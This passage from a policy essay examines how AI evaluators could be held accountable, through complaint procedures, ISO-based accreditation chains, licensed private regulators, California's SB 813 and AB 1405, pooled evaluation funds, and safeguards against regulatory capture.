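Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a set procedure for challenging results. They reviewed 68 papers on how researchers and developers report AI evaluations, and designed a short standard summary to accompany each model. It would list the tests, the prompting methods and any outside risk assessments, and come with a link to a complaint form and the name of the team responsible for replying. Developers would publish their criteria and deadlines for reviewing complaints, and a confirmed fault would lead to a correction or further testing.

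The proposal deals mainly with developers' reports on their own models, but benchmark providers could adopt the same procedure. In November 2024 it would have given Cohere a named contact and a date for an answer. It would have helped the mathematicians less, because they needed to know about OpenAI's involvement before they agreed to write problems. The team that receives a complaint would work for the organisation under challenge, and the procedure would not oblige that organisation to open its private records.

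Arena could easily publish some of the missing information. It could show beside each score how many variants the developer had tested and how many votes each had received, without naming unreleased models. Readers could then estimate how much of the score might be luck.

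## Accrediting and licensing AI evaluators

No higher body could order Arena or Epoch AI to answer a complaint. By contrast, a company's certificate for the way it manages AI depends on a chain of organisations, in which each checks the one below it and those at the top review one another. Researchers and legislators have proposed related arrangements for organisations that test AI models, usually with a government licence at the top instead of peer review.

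### The chain behind an AI certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, tells a company how to assign responsibility for its AI systems and deal with their risks. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so other organisations do the checking:

1. A certification body, usually a commercial firm, audits the company and issues the certificate. It must itself follow ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management.
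2. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.
3. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate the national body from time to time. Those that pass accept one another's accreditations under an international agreement.

Suppose a recruitment company has such a certificate, and its AI system rejects a disabled applicant who suspects discrimination. She can complain to the company and then to the certification body, where someone not previously involved in the matter must make or approve the decision. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If it does nothing, she can ask the accreditation body to look at the certification body's conduct. A complaint about the accreditation body goes to the association that runs the international agreement.

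The association is the last step in the chain. It consists mainly of accreditation bodies, which can suspend one of their own from the agreement but can't withdraw the company's certificate. Each body also considers a different question. The certification body checks whether the company's management meets the standard, the accreditation body checks whether the certification body followed its rules, and the association checks whether the accreditation body supervised it properly. Only a court or regulator outside the chain could rule on whether the company discriminated against the applicant.

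The company pays the certification body that assesses it, and the certification body pays the accreditation body that oversees it. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, interviewed for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, accepts that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". He sees accreditation as the remedy, because accreditors make sure everyone follows the same rules.

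### Whether peer evaluation finds weak certifiers

Nobody seems to have measured how often this kind of peer evaluation exposes a careless certifier of AI management, and ISO/IEC 42006 is too new for a long record. A simple calculation suggests that the chance could be small. Suppose a national body accredits 60 certifiers, one of which gives 5 per cent of its certificates to companies that don't deserve them. The visiting peers look at three certifiers chosen at random, so they have a 5 per cent chance of picking the careless one. If they then examine ten of its certificates, the probability of coming across at least one bad one is

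1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The overall chance is 0.05 × 0.40, or about 2 per cent, even if the peers recognise every bad certificate they see. They would do much better if they could use complaints to decide where to look.

Hospital inspections offer some evidence about how often accreditors miss problems. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office compared inspections by the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, with repeat inspections by state agencies. The agencies found serious deficiencies in 157 of 500 accredited hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them in 123 of the 157. Some problems may have arisen between the two visits, and peers did not carry out the second inspection. Still, an accreditor's records are unlikely to show deficiencies it did not notice, so peer evaluators who mostly read those records could miss them too.

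### Accrediting the people who test models

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Evaluators such as METR are closer to testing laboratories, which have their own accreditation standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that accreditation is the first infrastructure he would build, because clients can't tell which evaluators can do the work.

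*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from forensic science. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose correct results the organiser already knows. Where possible, the organiser slips the samples into ordinary work so that staff don't know which cases are tests. An accreditor could similarly give several AI evaluators a model with a hidden fault that the accreditor already knows about, and see which of them find it.

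Such a test would reveal careless evaluators, but an evaluator can apply a method perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate research institutions to validate the methods. They would also let an evaluator report that no reliable method exists for a question. For some dangerous capabilities, that may be the only finding an evaluator can honestly report, and an accreditor that rewarded confident answers would discourage it.

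### Private regulators with a liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes going further than accreditation. A government commission would license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer for injury or damage that other people caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

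Under this arrangement, a developer would answer to a regulator it had selected, and the regulator would answer to the commission. Someone whose house burned down after a criminal misused a certified model could no longer take the developer to court for ordinary negligence. Ball argues that courts handle such cases poorly because judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, most cases settle before anyone establishes the facts, and only about half the money awarded reaches the victims. He also compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers are not generally liable for their customers' crimes.

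The obvious danger is that developers would all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball has an ingenious answer, which is that a regulator that lost its licence for negligence would take every client's protection with it. Suppose ten developers share a lenient regulator. One is careful and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a major harm in a given year, while the other nine have a 5 per cent chance each. If their risks are independent, the probability of at least one major harm is

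1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.38.

If a strict regulator oversaw ten careful developers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If the commission revoked the licence after every such harm, a careful developer would have a strong reason to avoid a lenient regulator.

But the commission may hesitate to revoke a licence, because the more developers a regulator has attracted, the more companies would lose their protection at once, including some that had done nothing wrong. Ball himself calls revocation a "blunt instrument" for serious misconduct. A regulator with most of the industry as clients might reasonably expect to keep its licence, much as JTC 21's experts had little reason to fear that the European Commission would take over their work. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on new clients, would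 be easier to impose, so the threat of them would be more believable.

The proposal gives regulators room to experiment and might attract more expertise than a government agency could, but it includes little about appeals. A developer that loses its certificate could presumably try another regulator, while members of the public who think a certificate is undeserved would have no comparable option.

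### How California rewrote the idea

When first introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 closely resembled this proposal. The state's Attorney General would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of these organisations. Fathom was also one of Ball's employers when he published his framework.

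The committee's staff described a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts it on the road anyway. If one of its cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. The bill did little to prevent this, because each certifier would audit its own independence and the Attorney General could not alter a certifier's plan for checking developers.

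Industry groups opposed the bill too, partly because they thought it gave them too small a role. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the full defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which evidence could overturn. He also agreed to rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

Legislators later removed the presumption and gave the task of designation to a proposed state commission, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. The June 2026 version would have made this commission an audit standards board, which would have written two sets of standards for auditors, one for compliance with state law and one for safety well beyond what that law requires. Such a board would make evaluations easier to compare by deciding what evaluators must check. But developers could still choose which evaluator to hire, which is the main reason evaluators may be lenient.

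The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 also dropped the commission. It gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which has until 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the company under assessment pay the evaluator at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature each year, but the law doesn't require them to publish their assessments. The agency will also write procedures for suspending or removing an evaluator, though the law itself sets out no appeal.

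No company has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over a harm, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This is much better for injured people than the original bill. Because a favourable assessment is worth less to developers, they have less reason to look for a lenient evaluator, but also less reason to seek an assessment at all.

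A companion law, AB 1405, gives the public a small part. The agency must open a register of AI auditors by 2029, and any individual will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law. This rule may not cover safety tests that developers commission voluntarily.

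An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating the day after signing a favourable report. Running the register will also cost money, and the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

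### Taking the choice away from developers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get the top rating for a package of risky mortgages from one agency would try another. Kalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that licensing evaluators is not enough, because the rating agencies were lenient despite having government recognition. Three proposals would stop AI developers from choosing their own evaluators.

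The simplest proposal is a common fund, described in Tech Policy Press. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

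The fund would depend on developers' willingness to keep paying. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A developer could likewise keep all its promises to the fund and then decline to renew them after a critical report.

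The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Industry fees would pay for the audits, and the government would oversee the auditing firms directly. But the fee scheme is opt-in, so the developers that most need a strict auditor could stay away. Unless customers or insurers pressed them to join, the clearinghouse would mostly examine companies already willing to face scrutiny.

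Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory. A designation body would decide which evaluators qualify for which kinds of work, so an organisation approved to assess AI tutors could not automatically test models for hacking ability. A separately governed fund administrator would invite bids, assign the work and pay in stages. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

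The designation body would check some evaluations at random, as well as important ones and any that had attracted credible complaints. If an evaluator's conclusions lacked support, it would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from new work. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access to information, and a panel of other approved evaluators would hear technical objections to findings. The panel would subject evaluators to peer review with consequences, which most AI evaluators do not face.

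| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can remove it | What the public sees | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | The developer | Presumably the developer | A government commission | The regulator's standards | Not specified |
| SB 813 as enacted | The company under assessment | That company, if it agrees to | A state agency | The state's criteria | Not specified |
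| Audit standards board (SB 813, June 2026) | Left open | Left open | A state agency, under the board's procedures | The audit standards | Not specified |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Mainly developers | The fund, by giving it no more work | Left to future standards | Not specified |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse, through accreditation | Not among the main recommendations | Not among the main recommendations |
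| Compulsory fund with a designation body | The fund administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | The designation body | A short statement on each evaluation, plus combined findings | An arbitrator or an expert panel |

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that these changes could matter a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In research published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

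The economists introduced the changes together, so their results don't show how much assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than a model's willingness to deceive. The study is still much stronger evidence than the credit rating example, because it compares auditors under two systems at the same time. It supports giving a central body the power both to assign evaluators and to repeat some of their work.

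### Who oversees the licensing body

A central body that selects, pays and removes evaluators could do a lot of damage if it were captured, that is, if it came to serve the companies or politicians it should restrain. One way this could happen is through the experts it hires. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading developers, who often share views about which AI risks matter. A licensing body that recruited from this group might approve evaluators who shared its views and regard others as unqualified.

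Two of the authors work for Humane Intelligence, which sells evaluation services and could gain from their proposal to extend licensed evaluation to the many businesses that use AI. Their argument for it is still good, because a school that buys an AI tutor needs to know how the tutor works with its pupils, and a test for catastrophic risk wouldn't show that. But requiring more evaluations also creates more customers for evaluators, so people outside the profession should decide which uses of AI need evaluation.

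Politicians are another source of pressure. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license the evaluators of frontier models. That same month, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments, and they could similarly tell a licensing body which evaluators to approve. The draft would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. People harmed by a careless evaluator's mistakes could not sue it, so it would answer mainly to CAISI.

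The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' political independence. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work under a federal clearinghouse. This would make it harder for officials to rewrite an audit, but they could still influence the clearinghouse's choice of auditor.

Kalkar and colleagues instead divide the work among many bodies, so that no organisation both makes a rule and checks its own compliance with it. They would also have a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget. This makes capture harder, since a developer would have to win over several organisations. But it also lets each body blame another, a problem Papadopoulos found in policy networks. If a dangerous model passed its evaluation, the evaluator might blame the approved method, the designation body might blame the evaluator,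 and the fund administrator might say it had followed the published rules for assigning work.

Kalkar and colleagues say much less about who would hold the designation body to account. They suggest that it could be private, like ABET, which accredits engineering degrees in the US and elsewhere and has a formal appeals procedure. A private body would have some protection from changes of government, but a public one is easier to challenge in court and easier for a legislature to question. These are strong reasons to prefer a public body, because its decisions could force an evaluator out of business or leave a dangerous model unexamined. As with CAISI, a law would need to protect the body's independence. It should also require the body to explain its decisions publicly.

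### The legal position in late 2026

Illinois has gone further than California. A law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the Illinois law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a high-level summary of the findings, and the state's Attorney General can see the full report. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Because developers hire their own auditors, they still have an incentive to choose lenient ones.

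Connecticut's law, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot with up to five approved organisations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass a voluntary assessment can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, a weaker reward than the shield in Ball's proposal. Virginia has ordered a study, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

Congress had enacted nothing comparable by October. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to have an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months. Like the bill to put CAISI into law, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by January 2027. The pooled fund and the clearinghouse were still proposals, and most of the institutions in Kalkar and colleagues' design did not yet exist.

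California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Since the agency has another year to write its criteria, there may be no designated evaluators for some time after that.

### A part for people who are not experts

Americans seem comfortable with experts writing the rules. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 56 per cent trusted independent experts to develop safeguards for AI, and 67 per cent had a positive impression of verification organisations. Fathom was campaigning for such organisations, so a survey by someone else would be more persuasive. People who trust experts in general may also still want to object when a particular evaluator does a bad job.

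The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have given outsiders the most direct role, with one seat on its seven-member commission for civil society and another for someone representing workers' interests. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could understand every field in which companies use AI. That is a fair criticism of asking them to write technical standards, but members can ask who a medical chatbot's mistakes would harm without knowing how to test it.

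The enacted law replaced the commission with working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", so they have no guaranteed seats. People affected by AI therefore have a weaker position than engineers from the companies whose systems the evaluators will assess.

Public comment is another possibility. California's general rulemaking law requires agencies to publish proposed regulations and respond to objections. The Chamber complained that the June version was unclear about whether this procedure would apply to the commission's standards. The enacted text doesn't mention the procedure, although it may still apply if the agency's criteria amount to regulations. A duty to reply would be valuable because officials would have to read objections to answer them in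 writing, and a court could compare the answers with the decision.

SB 813's history shows that objections can change a decision. Consumer lawyers and campaign groups opposed the bill's liability shield in 2025. The lawyers argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good safety standard as evidence of care, without letting it block a claim. The shield was first weakened and then removed, and the enacted law comes close to the lawyers' position. In July 2026 the campaign group Encode asked that the legislature appoint some of the commission's members, and the bill's author agreed to two such appointments.

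These organised groups had staff who could follow a bill through many versions, and they were dealing with elected politicians. The hearings therefore show much less about whether an individual could influence an agency that licenses evaluators. Under AB 1405, any individual will be able to report an auditor once the register opens, but the official summary of the law mentions no duty to tell them the outcome. The agency could make reporting more useful by publishing the number of complaints, its decisions and its reasons.

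None of the main proposals includes a citizens' panel, in which randomly selected members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland used one to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The panel recommended a change in 2017, parliament called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change the following year. Politicians might have acted without the panel, but the case shows that a legislature can take such advice seriously on a difficult moral question.

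A panel would be better suited to deciding how much risk justifies delaying a useful model, or which harms evaluators should examine first, than to deciding whether an evaluator had used enough test questions. A licensing body could consult a panel on risk and priorities every few years and publish a reply to each recommendation. Evaluators would then have priorities from outside their profession, and the public could see where the licensing body had rejected the panel's advice.
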